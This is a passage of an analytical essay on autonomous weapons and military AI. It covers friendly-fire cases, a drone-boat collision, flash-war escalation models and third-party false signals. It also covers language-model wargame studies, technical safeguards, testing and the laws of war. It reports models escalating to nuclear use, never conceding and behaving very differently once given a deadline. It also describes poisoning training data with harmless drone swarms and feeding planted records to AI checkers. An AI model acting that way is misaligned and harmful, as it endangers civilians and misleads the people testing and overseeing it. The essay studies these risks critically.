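Interceptor drones, which chase and destroy attack drones, add to the traffic. In July 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky set a goal of at least 1,000 of them a day. If 1,000 flew each day and one in 1,000 picked a wrong target, there would be about one such mistake a day. Ukraine also hunts drones with crewed aircraft and helicopters, and flies its own long-range drones through the same airspace. Many interceptors still have a pilot who watches the target through a camera and should usually recognise a helicopter. Telling one small drone from another at night is much harder, and the loss from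 a mistake is so small that units may have no reason to report it.

### Drone boats off California, 2025

The clearest collision between two autonomous machines happened in a test rather than in combat. In July 2025, the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when one stalled. While officials worked on a software fault, another drone boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported that August. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies made the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) called it apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

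Weeks earlier, in a separate Navy test, an accident involving another autonomous BlackSea boat and a crewed support boat had thrown the support boat's captain into the water, according to Dawn's version of the Reuters report.

TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) lists the causes as software problems, communication failures and human error, and mentions a need for better coordination between the boats' onboard systems and external software. Poor coordination of this kind can persist when different companies build the parts. Still, one boat had broken down before the July collision, so the two boats were not both working as intended. The public accounts also don't establish whether the moving boat failed to detect the obstacle or detected it but failed to turn.

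The boats were experimental, and tests are meant to find such problems, so the collision is weak evidence of how often fielded boats would hit each other. The test conditions were easier than war in one respect, because nobody was jamming the boats or trying to deceive them.

### How many cases involve autonomy on both sides

| Case | Automation on each side | Cause | Deception | When people recognised the error |
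|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Ship: automated tracking, but the captain decided to fire. Jets: crewed | Faulty identification and data links, a false belief that all jets had landed, poor teamwork | None reported | Within about a minute, though nobody ordered a cease-fire for almost five |
| *Hessen*, 2024 | Ship: radar tracking, with the crew apparently deciding. Drone: remotely piloted | Transponder off, allied commands that did not share information | None reported | After both missiles had missed |
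| Kuwait, 2026 | Reportedly a piloted fighter against crewed jets | Not public | None reported | The same day, after the loss of all three jets |
| Friendly jamming in Ukraine | Jammers: manual or automatic. Drones: mostly piloted, some self-guiding at the end | Shared frequencies, poor coordination | None needed, since jamming only blocks a signal | Often unclear, because enemy jamming looks the same |
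| Drone boats, July 2025 | Both autonomous | Software fault, communication failures, human error | None | Immediately |

None of the three shootings is an interaction among autonomous systems. The collision off California is the only documented incident here with autonomous machines on both sides, but it involved a malfunction. Friendly jamming best fits the other half of the definition, that nothing malfunctions, because the jammer and the drone can both be working perfectly, but a person usually controls at least one of them. None of these cases therefore strictly meets the whole definition. Citing the shootings as proof that autonomous weapons already interact dangerously overstates the evidence.

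The count covers only what outsiders have learned, often by accident. A German military news site first reported the *Hessen* incident. Reuters obtained videos of the boats. The attempt on the third Super Hornet became widely known only when the Navy released its investigation nearly a year later, with many conclusions blacked out. Armed forces can hide the loss of a small drone far more easily than the loss of a fighter whose crew has parachuted down among local people.

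The Congressional Research Service's list of aircraft losses in the Iran war has more detail on crewed F-15Es than on uncrewed MQ-9 Reapers. It gives the location of each of the four F-15E losses and attributes three of them to friendly fire. For the Reapers, it cites a single news report, based on three officials, that the United States had lost at least 45. It does not break those losses down by cause, so friendly fire could account for several of them or none.

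A strict count of zero is therefore weak evidence that such interactions are rare. If ten had happened, and each independently had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would still be a 35 percent chance that outsiders had heard of none.

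## Escalation when both sides respond at machine speed

Suppose two hostile fleets set their weapons to answer an attack automatically. Software on one ship mistakes a drone for a missile and fires at the ship that seems to have launched it. The other fleet's software detects a real attack and fires back, and the two sides may exchange several more rounds before an admiral finishes reading the first report. This is usually called a flash war, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists it among the common worries about military AI.

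Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues that an armed force feels pressure to speed up when its enemy reacts faster, even if it distrusts its own software. People then adjust only the general instructions instead of making individual decisions, so they can't stop a particular exchange in time. Enemies also can't test their systems together beforehand. Scharre made this argument in Foreign Policy (2018) and later in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

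Scharre thinks fighting like this, with thousands of cooperating drones along a whole front, may be several decades away. He says forces have not widely used today's automatic modes in combat.

The argument that machine-speed responses could cause escalation assumes that leaders would be too slow to intervene, which is plausible for some weapons. It also assumes that the exchange would grow while they tried to catch up. This second claim needs separate evidence, because a fast exchange could also die down.

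### The crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre's main comparison is with the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points (about 9 percent), mostly within minutes, and then regained much of the loss. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by the American market regulators CFTC and SEC, describes two liquidity crises, or shortages of willing traders. One was in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index, and the other was in individual shares.

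The regulators attributed the flash crash to a large sale on an already bad day. A fund manager's program, set to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, sold about 35,000 of them, worth $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day, according to passages quoted in the journal article *The Flash Crash*. The exchange's software then stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and prices began to recover, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

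The crash does show that programs can produce a disaster together while each behaves normally. Research slides also titled *The Flash Crash* report that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, traded the same way that day as on the three days before, but did not cause the crash. The fastest programs were present on all four days and the market crashed only on the last, so speed can't be the whole explanation.

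The comparison with markets is weakest on how to stop the escalation. The exchange could halt all E-Mini trading at once because every trade went through its computers. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said that the pause gave participants time to enter, change or cancel orders. Many of them had a financial reason to return because prices were low. Enemies have no common operator who can freeze both sides, and if one of them stops for five seconds, the other can use the time to destroy its remaining forces. The sinking of a ship also can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel an absurd trade, such as the sale of a share for a penny.

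Market halts have worked fairly well since 2010. Under the current rules, a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 can stop trading across the American stock market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends it for the day. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed these rules, concluded that the halts of March 2020 seemed to calm the market without doing harm. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes similar circuit breakers for military AI. Scharre doubts that anyone can call a timeout in a war, although Rodriguez, who interviewed him, lists circuit breakers among the measures he favours.

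An army could at least limit its own automatic fire. During the crash, however, similar limits at some trading firms made things worse. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firms' programs reached safety thresholds and held back, which removed buyers when the market most needed them. In a battle, a side that stops firing reduces the violence, at least for the moment, but exposes itself if the enemy carries on. A one-sided halt needs no agreement, but it is much riskier than the kind that worked in 2010.

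### When an exchange grows and when it dies out

Let each exchange of fire multiply the force used by r, and let it take t seconds. If nobody intervenes for T seconds, there are T/t exchanges, and the force is multiplied by

r^(T/t).

Suppose leaders need five minutes to find out what is happening and stop it, so T = 300. The force at the end, as a multiple of the force at the start, is then:

| r | 60-second exchanges | 10-second exchanges |
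|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 237 |

With r = 1.2, making the exchanges six times faster turns a modest increase into an enormous one, while with r = 0.8 it makes the fighting die out sooner. Speed therefore magnifies the escalation or decline that the two sides' rules for replying would have produced anyway, but doesn't cause escalation by itself.

These rules can make an exchange grow even if neither side wants it to. Suppose each side replies with a times the force it thinks it has received, and it sees m times the force the enemy used. Each reply is then r = a × m times as large as the attack it answers, and the exchange grows if r is above 1. A side that means to reply exactly in kind (a = 1) but overestimates every attack by 20 percent (m = 1.2) has r = 1.2. If both sides reply with 80 percent of what they see, and see accurately, r is 0.8 and the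 exchange shrinks. If somebody then adds enough false tracks to make each attack look 50 percent larger (m = 1.5), r rises to 1.2 and the exchange grows.

One restrained side may be enough to prevent escalation. If one side replies with 1.2 times the force it receives and the other with 0.8 times, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.96, so the exchange slowly shrinks. But the restrained side always takes heavier fire than it returns, which its commanders may not accept for long.

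The figure of 237 shouldn't be taken literally, because if the first attack used ten missiles, the last would need about 2,370, far more than a group of ships carries. A real exchange would probably end when the launchers were empty, or spread to other targets, such as airfields on land. A missile flying at 900 metres per second also takes nearly two minutes to travel 100 kilometres. If each side waits until it is hit before replying, five minutes allows only two or three exchanges, and with r = 1.2 the force grows about 1.6-fold. Ten-second exchanges are possible if each side reacts to the other's launches, if they fight at very short range, or if they use jamming and cyber attacks. Rodriguez's summary of the interview says that cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed.

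No public measurement of r appears to exist for any pair of real weapon systems, so the model can show what a flash war would require but not how likely one is.

### A false signal from a third party

Suppose that two states, A and B, have warships close together during a crisis, and a third party wants them to fight. It feeds the system on A's ship a false track that looks like a missile from B. A's software responds by firing at B's ship. B's sensors correctly detect a real attack, and B's software fires back. The third party can then switch off its signal, because every later attack is real. If r is above 1, the fighting grows. If r is 0.8, the force falls to about a third after five exchanges, though the first shots may already have killed people.

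A's records would show a missile from B followed by A's reply, while B's would show an unprovoked attack by A. Neither side would have falsified its records, but each would blame the other. Investigators who compared the two sets could see that A had recorded a missile that B never launched. But enemies seldom hand over their targeting records, and each would suspect the other of editing them. A would probably conclude that B was lying about the launch, and B would probably conclude that A had invented the missile as an excuse, so neither would have much reason to look for a third party.

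Experts have worried about related dangers for years. RAND (2020), an American research organisation, drew on experts who feared that an adversary might subvert even a very capable AI. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes how commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that someone has fed wrong information.

No public case appears to show a third party starting a fight this way, and it would be difficult to do. The third party would need to know that both ships were on automatic, or that their crews would fire as readily as software. It would also have no control over how the fighting developed. However, a false signal could start the same sequence by accident, for example if a country broadcast it only to protect its own coast.

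### What people did in RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This is worrying because a commander who gives machines more control to look determined shortens t at the tensest moment of the crisis.

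RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If so, r could stay high even after one side had begun to hold back.

RAND calls the study exploratory. As in most such games, people presumably decided how the imaginary machines would behave, so the escalation is much better evidence of what informed people expect from autonomous systems than of what those systems would do.

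### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024) later had a language model play the leaders of all eight fictional nations in a simulation, responding to each other for 14 simulated days. The nations chose from 27 actions, and the researchers scored each choice from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They tested five models from three starting points (neutral, an invasion and a cyber attack) and ran each simulation ten times.

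*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five language models tested escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback. These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, are old.

Elbaum and Panter then tested whether an ordinary user could reduce the escalation. They repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each variation ten times. The average escalation score was 6.37 at the usual "temperature", which sets how random the model's choices are. Turning the randomness almost off cut the score to 3.33, a drop of 48 percent. Telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut it to 2.76, a drop of 57 percent.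 With neither change, the nations took about six nuclear actions across the ten runs, but they took none with the de-escalation prompt.

It is encouraging that such simple changes lowered the scores so much. But part of the temperature effect may come from the scoring. Because the mildest action scores −2 and the worst 60, random choices push the average up. The study also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their other goals, so a model that gave in to every demand could have scored very well. The de-escalation prompt also didn't eliminate escalation, since the average score on the last day was still 6.5, compared with 11.1 without the prompt.

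*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other in 21 nuclear crisis games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the stated intention. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

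The game's rules probably explain part of the complete lack of concessions, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a big enough lead won the game, so a concession tended to lose territory. The lack of concessions would be more alarming in a game where they could benefit the side making them.

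Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six out of eight when there was one. On Payne's scale, which runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, its typical peak rose from 175 to 900. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not be the only cause. The deadline was a limit on turns, and no model had to answer in seconds, so it tested how a model acts when it is about to lose rather than how it acts at machine speed.

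Payne also gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally coming out one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. The side that had the accident knew about it, but to its opponent the action looked deliberate. Of the three moves that reached all-out nuclear war, Gemini chose one on purpose, and the other two were lesser choices by GPT-5.2 that accidents made more severe. These accidents are the closest any of these studies comes to a false signal. A forged attack could be harder to sort out, because after an accident at least one side knows the truth and could try to explain.

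Drinkall found that in 90 simulated conflicts, the models accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on. The average score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall does not claim that this predicts how versions of the models adapted for military use would behave.

Simulated advisers can't show how a fielded system would act, because the military version may have different training and instructions, works with real data, and usually advises a person who can ignore it. A language model that picks a nuclear strike from a menu is also poor evidence about air-defence software, which may follow fixed rules for firing at a track. None of these simulations measured how long an exchange takes or how two real systems respond to each other, and the flash-war argument depends on both. War on the Rocks published a call to calibrate AI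 players and "move beyond anecdote", which seems about right given the current evidence.

The simulations are more useful as a warning about testing. GPT-5.2 looked almost passive until Payne gave it a deadline, so a developer who had tested it only without deadlines would have badly misjudged it.

### Reasons to expect less escalation

Better information could make leaders less likely to panic. Scharre himself sees a legitimate case for AI in nuclear warning systems, where it could detect an attack earlier and make the warning more reliable. Leaders may now have only minutes to decide after an alarm. They have less need to hurry if their weapons could survive a first strike, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on such survivable forces.

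Information from good sensors could calm one government but frighten its rival, because the sensors can also find the rival's missiles. Defense One reports the fear that AI could persuade a country that its nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable, which might lead it to take drastic steps.

Another hope is that governments will tolerate the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because the expected 150 deaths would not be proportionate. In the model, this is a reply with r well below 1. But an enemy who expects a mild response may shoot at drones more often, and RAND's wargame suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Incidents would probably become more frequent but individually less dangerous, and it is hard to say which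 effect is larger.

I think the most convincing reply is that leaders will keep the biggest decisions for themselves. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Software that can fire a ship's missiles can't order an invasion, which limits what a flash war could do by itself. People can also follow the kind of vague order Scharre describes, to defend themselves without starting a war, and such an order may be hard to write into software.

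Still, after five minutes of automatic fighting, those leaders might face sunken ships, dead sailors and a false account of who fired first. They could still stop, but they would be under heavy pressure to continue. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, argues in an essay for CSIS that tactical decisions always have strategic effects, and that a false positive could set off a spiral of escalation nobody intended.

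### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker, watching for American missiles, when a siren sounded and the word "launch" appeared on a screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The satellite warning system reported one launch and then four more.

Scharre describes what Petrov did with the few minutes he had. Petrov knew the system was new and didn't entirely trust it. He also thought an American first strike would use far more than five missiles. He called the ground radar stations, which should have detected missiles coming over the horizon, but they had detected nothing. Petrov later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

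The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a fault. Suppose a real attack and a fault were equally likely at first. As a rough guess, one real attack in 20 would begin with only a few missiles, while nine faults in ten would show only a few. Seeing only a few would then lower the chance of a real attack from 50 percent to about 5 percent. An automatic system that responded to any reported launch would not have used this evidence.

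A simple rule requiring radar confirmation might also have stopped the alarm, so Petrov's case doesn't prove that only a person could have got it right. He had no power to launch missiles, and his superiors might have hesitated even if he had reported an attack. But the pause gave him time to compare the alarm with evidence from outside the satellite system. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide and almost no other evidence to check.

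Petrov was also dealing with a fault that nobody had designed to convince him. Someone forging an attack would know that five missiles look odd, so they might show 200 and try to spoof the radars as well. A pause would then help only if the officer could check a sensor that the forger had not spoofed.

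## Technical checks and what they cost in time

Petrov had a few minutes to call the radar stations. In the earlier missile example, a ship's crew has 68 seconds to launch against a slow missile and 19 against a fast one. Staff planning to strike a building may have days, so they can easily do checks that the crew may not have time for.

In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) modelled missile defence around this limit. They divided the time that a threat allows among the steps of the kill chain and simulated four scenarios. People made the decisions in the low-stress scenario, AI helped them in the two moderate ones, and software made every decision in the high-stress one. The subjects they left for future work included the timing of human decisions and the simulation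 of several engagements, both of which matter a great deal in judging whether a crew has time for a check.

Suppose the ship's software needs 10 seconds to form a reliable track and its launcher needs 5 to respond. That leaves 53 seconds for checks against the slow missile. Confirmation from a second radar might take 12 seconds and a person's judgment 30, leaving 11 to spare. Against the fast missile, only 4 seconds remain, too few for either check.

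The delays in this table are also rough estimates.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated signals and messages | Data that an outsider has forged or altered | False data from a genuine sender, stolen keys, real signals that someone replays late | Usually well under a second |
| Cross-checks between unlike sensors | A false signal that affects one kind of sensor | Errors with a shared source, convincing physical decoys | Seconds if both are already watching, minutes or hours if one must move |
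| Source and age labels | Old records, copies that look like separate sightings | A false record with a recent date | Almost none at the time of the strike |
| Confidence thresholds | Doubtful identifications | Confident mistakes | None above the threshold, time for another look below it |
| Limits on area, duration and rate of fire | No particular error, but they cap the damage from all of them | The first mistakes within the limits | None until the system reaches a limit |
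| Automatic fallback to a safe mode | Faults and conflicts that the system can detect | Deception that raises no alarm | Seconds to switch, then human speed |
| Independent review after a strike | Harm or causes that the first assessment missed | Cases that leave no evidence | None for that strike, hours or days if later ones wait |

### Messages and second sensors

To authenticate a message, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message, and a receiver with the right key checks the code. Someone who alters the message without the key has to guess the new code. The chance of guessing a 128-bit code correctly is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. The calculation is almost instant, but authenticating satellite navigation data can take longer. Europe's Galileo system releases the key for its civilian signal after the data that the key protects, so a receiver has to wait roughly half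 a minute to check the data.

Authentication shows who sent a message but not whether it is true. If a ship's radar registers a false echo as a real target, the ship will send the false track to its neighbours with a valid authentication code.

A second sensor can expose the false echo if the same trick doesn't work on both. Suppose false signals fool each of two sensors 5 percent of the time. Both are wrong 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the time if the errors are independent, and 5 percent if both sensors depend on one source. If only a tenth of each sensor's errors have a shared cause, both are wrong about 0.7 percent of the time, nearly three times as often as when the errors are independent.

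The 5 percent is also an average. An enemy who can fool both sensors will wait for an important night to do it, and the rate that night may be close to 100 percent.

Requiring two sensors to agree also means missing more real missiles, even if comparing their reports takes no time. If each sensor independently misses 5 percent of missiles, software that needs a report from both will miss 9.75 percent. A captain might therefore allow firing on one sensor's report when a track clearly behaves like a missile, and require both only when the track is ambiguous.

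### Labels and thresholds

A target record could state who first observed the target, when, with what kind of evidence, and which other records copy that observation. The date of the newest evidence about what people were doing in a building is more useful than the date of its last review. Staff reviewed the school building in Minab several times without correcting its entry, so a "last reviewed" date might have made the entry look current.

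Old evidence seems to be common. The Decoder reports that American data on targets in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and that the military has never connected at least two intelligence databases to its main target database. A label can't help a reviewer find a note if the reviewer's software doesn't search the system that holds it.

Suppose a rule requires a new review of 300 out of 1,000 targets because their evidence is more than two years old. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 50 hours of work, or two and a half hours for 20 people.

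A confidence threshold makes the software hold back any identification whose probability is too low. Let p be the probability that a track is a hostile missile, M the harm if the missile gets through, and F the harm from shooting down a friendly aircraft or an airliner. Firing is the better choice when pM > (1 − p)F, which means

p > F / (F + M).

If F is four times M, the software should be more than 80 percent sure. This check is only as reliable as the software's estimate of p. The experimental Air Force model that was right about 25 percent of the time would have passed, because its confidence score was 90 percent.

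A higher threshold also discards more real targets. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones for Ukraine, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting already captures less than half the targets because of camouflage.

### Limits, fallback and review

Limits on area, duration and rate of fire work even when nobody detects an error. If a weapon can fire only inside a marked area, for at most ten minutes, and no more than twice before a person renews its permission, the harm it can do is limited, whether the cause is a software bug or an unnoticed attack.

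The USS *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly jets within about a minute. A rule allowing only one missile until someone confirmed the target's identity would have prevented the near miss with the second jet. But against a real volley of missiles, the same rule could have led to the loss of the ship. An enemy who knows the rule can also try to draw the one permitted shot with a decoy.

With automatic fallback, the system switches to a safer mode when it detects a problem, for example from firing by itself to only recommending. Stopping is the safe mode when the system is working through a list of buildings to bomb, but it may be the most dangerous option on a ship under attack, and an enemy might trigger the switch on purpose. Operators also have to know which mode the system is in, or it may fire when they don't mean it to, as a Patriot did in 2003.

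A review after a strike comes too late for the first target but can protect later ones. An independent review needs evidence that wasn't in the original file, such as a witness or a new picture. Hudson (2026) complains in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that, after grave harm to civilians, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, order an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. A one-day pause in the Iran campaign would have delayed about 340 strikes. A pause limited to targets with similarly old evidence would have delayed fewer, and most of those could probably have waited.

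### A drone swarm as a worked hazard analysis

Cruz and colleagues applied a standard safety method to automated aids for air and missile defence. They started with an accident, identified the hazards that could lead to it, and traced each hazard back to failures in equipment, software or people, or to an enemy's actions. They then rated the risk of each failure and proposed ways to reduce it.

In one of three scenarios, operators facing a ballistic missile distrust the AI's advice and follow their own plans. The main remedies are time standards for the AI and regular updates to the operators' plans. In another, a high-level AI directs the defenders of an airfield to deal with enemy bombers, while the local AI prioritizes the cruise missiles the bombers have launched. The proposed remedy is better programming before deployment, with input from all the services.

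The remaining scenario is the most relevant to deception because the sensors work properly. An American destroyer has met several drone swarms, all apparently on surveillance. A much smaller swarm approaches, the software doesn't recognise it as a threat, and the drones attack. The team traces the accident to two hazards. The software either misidentifies the swarm or identifies it correctly but recommends an ineffective response. The team finds nine failures that could cause these hazards, including outdated data on enemy tactics, lost training data, and meaningless patterns the model has learned.

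The proposed remedies are sound programming, monthly updates to the training data, and backup data. Monthly updates would help with outdated tactics but could make deliberate deception more effective. If an enemy sends harmless swarms for three months, each update may add examples that train the software to ignore swarms. The backup data helps only if it was saved before the first of those swarms.

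Several of the safeguards in the table would also fail. The drones are real, so every sensor reports them correctly, and the software may classify them as harmless with high confidence. A rule based on distance looks more promising: the ship could treat any drone within a certain distance as a possible threat, whatever earlier drones did. This check takes almost no time, but it will sometimes make the ship fire at harmless drones. The team also analyses that accident and warns that it could provoke an enemy attack.

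The team's own summaries show a weakness in the method, since only two of the 29 failures listed for the three scenarios involve an adversary. Engineers probably find it easier to list the ways a part can break than the ways a clever person might mislead it. In the generic model of the firing step, however, three of the seven concerns involve an adversary. The team thinks this step needs an optional manual override, which is sensible, but few crews could make much use of one in 19 seconds.

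### Testing, and why it can't cover everything

Cruz and colleagues also wanted the Pentagon to direct how it would verify and validate such systems. In adversarial red-teaming, people try to defeat the system before an enemy does, as DARPA's SABER team is meant to. They look for unusual inputs to find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss, but a red team finds only the attacks it thinks of and has time to try.

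Exercises can test the staff as well as the software. Organisers can hide known false reports among real ones and count how many the staff approve. If the staff approve 20 of 50, their true approval rate for false reports is probably between 26 and 54 percent, a wide range but much better than no figure. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine, which gives the screeners practice at spotting something they almost never see. An armed force could do this during real operations only if it had a foolproof way to stop the false targets from reaching the weapons.

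Simulating several systems together can reveal mismatches between them, such as the *Gettysburg*'s failure to match transponder replies to shared tracks. But a simulation can't include the enemy's secret software, and its designers may leave out an important fault. Other units also need to learn the test results. CSIS cites a 2025 Government Accountability Office report that found "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned" in the Pentagon's effort to connect the command systems of its services and allies.

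Even a single system can face too many combinations of conditions to test. Suppose ten conditions matter, such as weather, jamming and software version, and each has four possible settings. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At a minute each, simulating them all would take about two years. A few dozen well-chosen runs can cover every pair of settings, but they may miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings combine.

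If 3,000 independent random test runs produce no failure, testers can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. This applies only to the mix of conditions they sampled, and an enemy will look for conditions outside that mix.

After deployment, someone therefore has to keep checking a random sample of the system's outputs against new evidence, and find out why the results change. The Pentagon now has fewer testing staff to do this work, and outsiders can't easily make up for the shortage. Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi published an attempt to measure its effect on civilians almost nine years later.

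### What Palantir added after Minab

After the school strike, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that look for anything that would disqualify a target, including errors that human reviewers may have missed. The Los Angeles Times cites one unnamed person for this description and for the claim that the work has caught some anomalies.

No published figures show how many anomalies or false warnings there were, or whether any target was removed from a list. It is also unclear whether a warning blocks a strike or only appears on a screen. Banner and Backbone's *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight*, a newsletter, reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's account of Minab inaccurate, but not which parts he disputes.

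Even a mediocre check of this kind could be worth having. Suppose five of 1,000 records are dangerously wrong, and the software flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It would flag about 54 records, including four of the five dangerous ones. At half an hour each, 20 people could investigate all 54 in about an hour and a half. But one dangerous record would still get through, and users would have more reason than before to assume that unflagged records were safe.

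The usefulness of the new functions also depends on what they search. If they search only the target's own file, they would not have found the analyst's 2019 note about the school. Comparing old and new satellite pictures might have revealed the new walls, and the military apparently had software that could do this. Albergotti reports that human reviewers look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike and commonly send any anomalies they notice for this kind of computer analysis. But errors they don't notice are not sent. Running the comparison on every target would take computing power and produce some false warnings, but it should fit within the same 24 to 48 hours.

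### A second AI as the checker

Using one AI to check another is attractive because it is fast, but both may miss the same errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the checker catches 80 percent of these errors, 10 remain. But if 30 of them come from false records that both models treat as true, the checker misses all 30. If it catches 80 percent of the other 20, 34 errors remain in total.

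Using a second model from a different company to check the first should help with some mistakes. The decal pattern described earlier worked far better on some image models than on others, so a second model might well have caught the first one's error. It would help less with a false record or a planted instruction that both models read. Until recently, the Pentagon had little choice of language models for classified work. Emil Michael, its research chief, said it had been "single-threaded on one vendor", according to CSIS, and promised not to let that happen again. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models.

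I think checking a target against different evidence is more valuable than checking it with a different model. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any anomalies. This could well have flagged the school in Minab. But an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so a mismatch should lead to a review rather than automatic removal from the target list.

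### Where the delay is worth it

Checks add little delay to planned strikes on buildings. Labels, picture comparisons and searches of public sources take seconds or minutes per target, and staff can do much of the work before a war begins. Commanders may object that checks give up the speed they wanted from the software, and this objection is stronger for mobile launchers. The automatic checks are still quick, but waiting for a drone to take another look may let the launcher escape.

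The objection is much stronger in missile defence. Suppose a 12-second check leaves the ship no time for a second shot, and each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of a hit. A missile then gets through 30 percent of the time instead of 9 percent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the apparent missiles are really friendly aircraft. The table assumes the check never makes a mistake.

| Apparent missiles | Friendly aircraft among them | Friends the check protects from being fired on | Extra missiles that get through |
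|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | About 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | About 21 |
| 11 (Patriot's engagements in 2003) | 2 | 2 | About 2 |

The last row uses Patriot's real record of nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, but the hit rate and the lost second shot are invented. On those assumptions, a commander might reasonably have decided for or against the check.

Even a crew with 19 seconds can use checks that are prepared in advance or that run while the software is forming the track. These include message authentication, comparison with sensors already covering the area, confidence thresholds and firing limits. The crew can't wait for a new picture or a phone call, and switching to manual control may leave it defenceless. A fleet can gain time by keeping a radar aircraft overhead. In the earlier example, this gave 13 minutes' warning of the slow missile, so the crew could call another radar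 station.

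## What law and military policy require of human judgment

A radar aircraft overhead can give a ship's crew minutes instead of seconds to check a track, though no treaty requires a navy to send one up. The law of armed conflict specifies what people must find out before they attack and how hard they must try to find it out, but it sets no minimum time for the decision.

### What the law asks of an attacker

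Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the fullest version of the rules on attacks. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and aim only at military targets. They must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The people who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the basic duties as binding.

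False information can defeat the purpose of these duties even when nobody intends to break them. If the file on a house lists no residents, the expected harm to civilians is zero, and almost any military advantage will outweigh it. The protocol also requires an attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that a house or a school is civilian, but this helps only if somebody has doubts. The reviewers of the school in Minab reportedly had few, and a skilled forger would try to keep other reviewers from having any.

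Many governments define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. An attacker who has decided to hit 1,000 targets in a day could argue that ten minutes per target was all that was practicable. This is a fair defence for the staff officer who received the list, but much less convincing for the commander who set the pace, because the duty also falls on planners and the pace is part of the method they choose. If the pace they set could excuse them, commanders could reduce their legal duties by hurrying.

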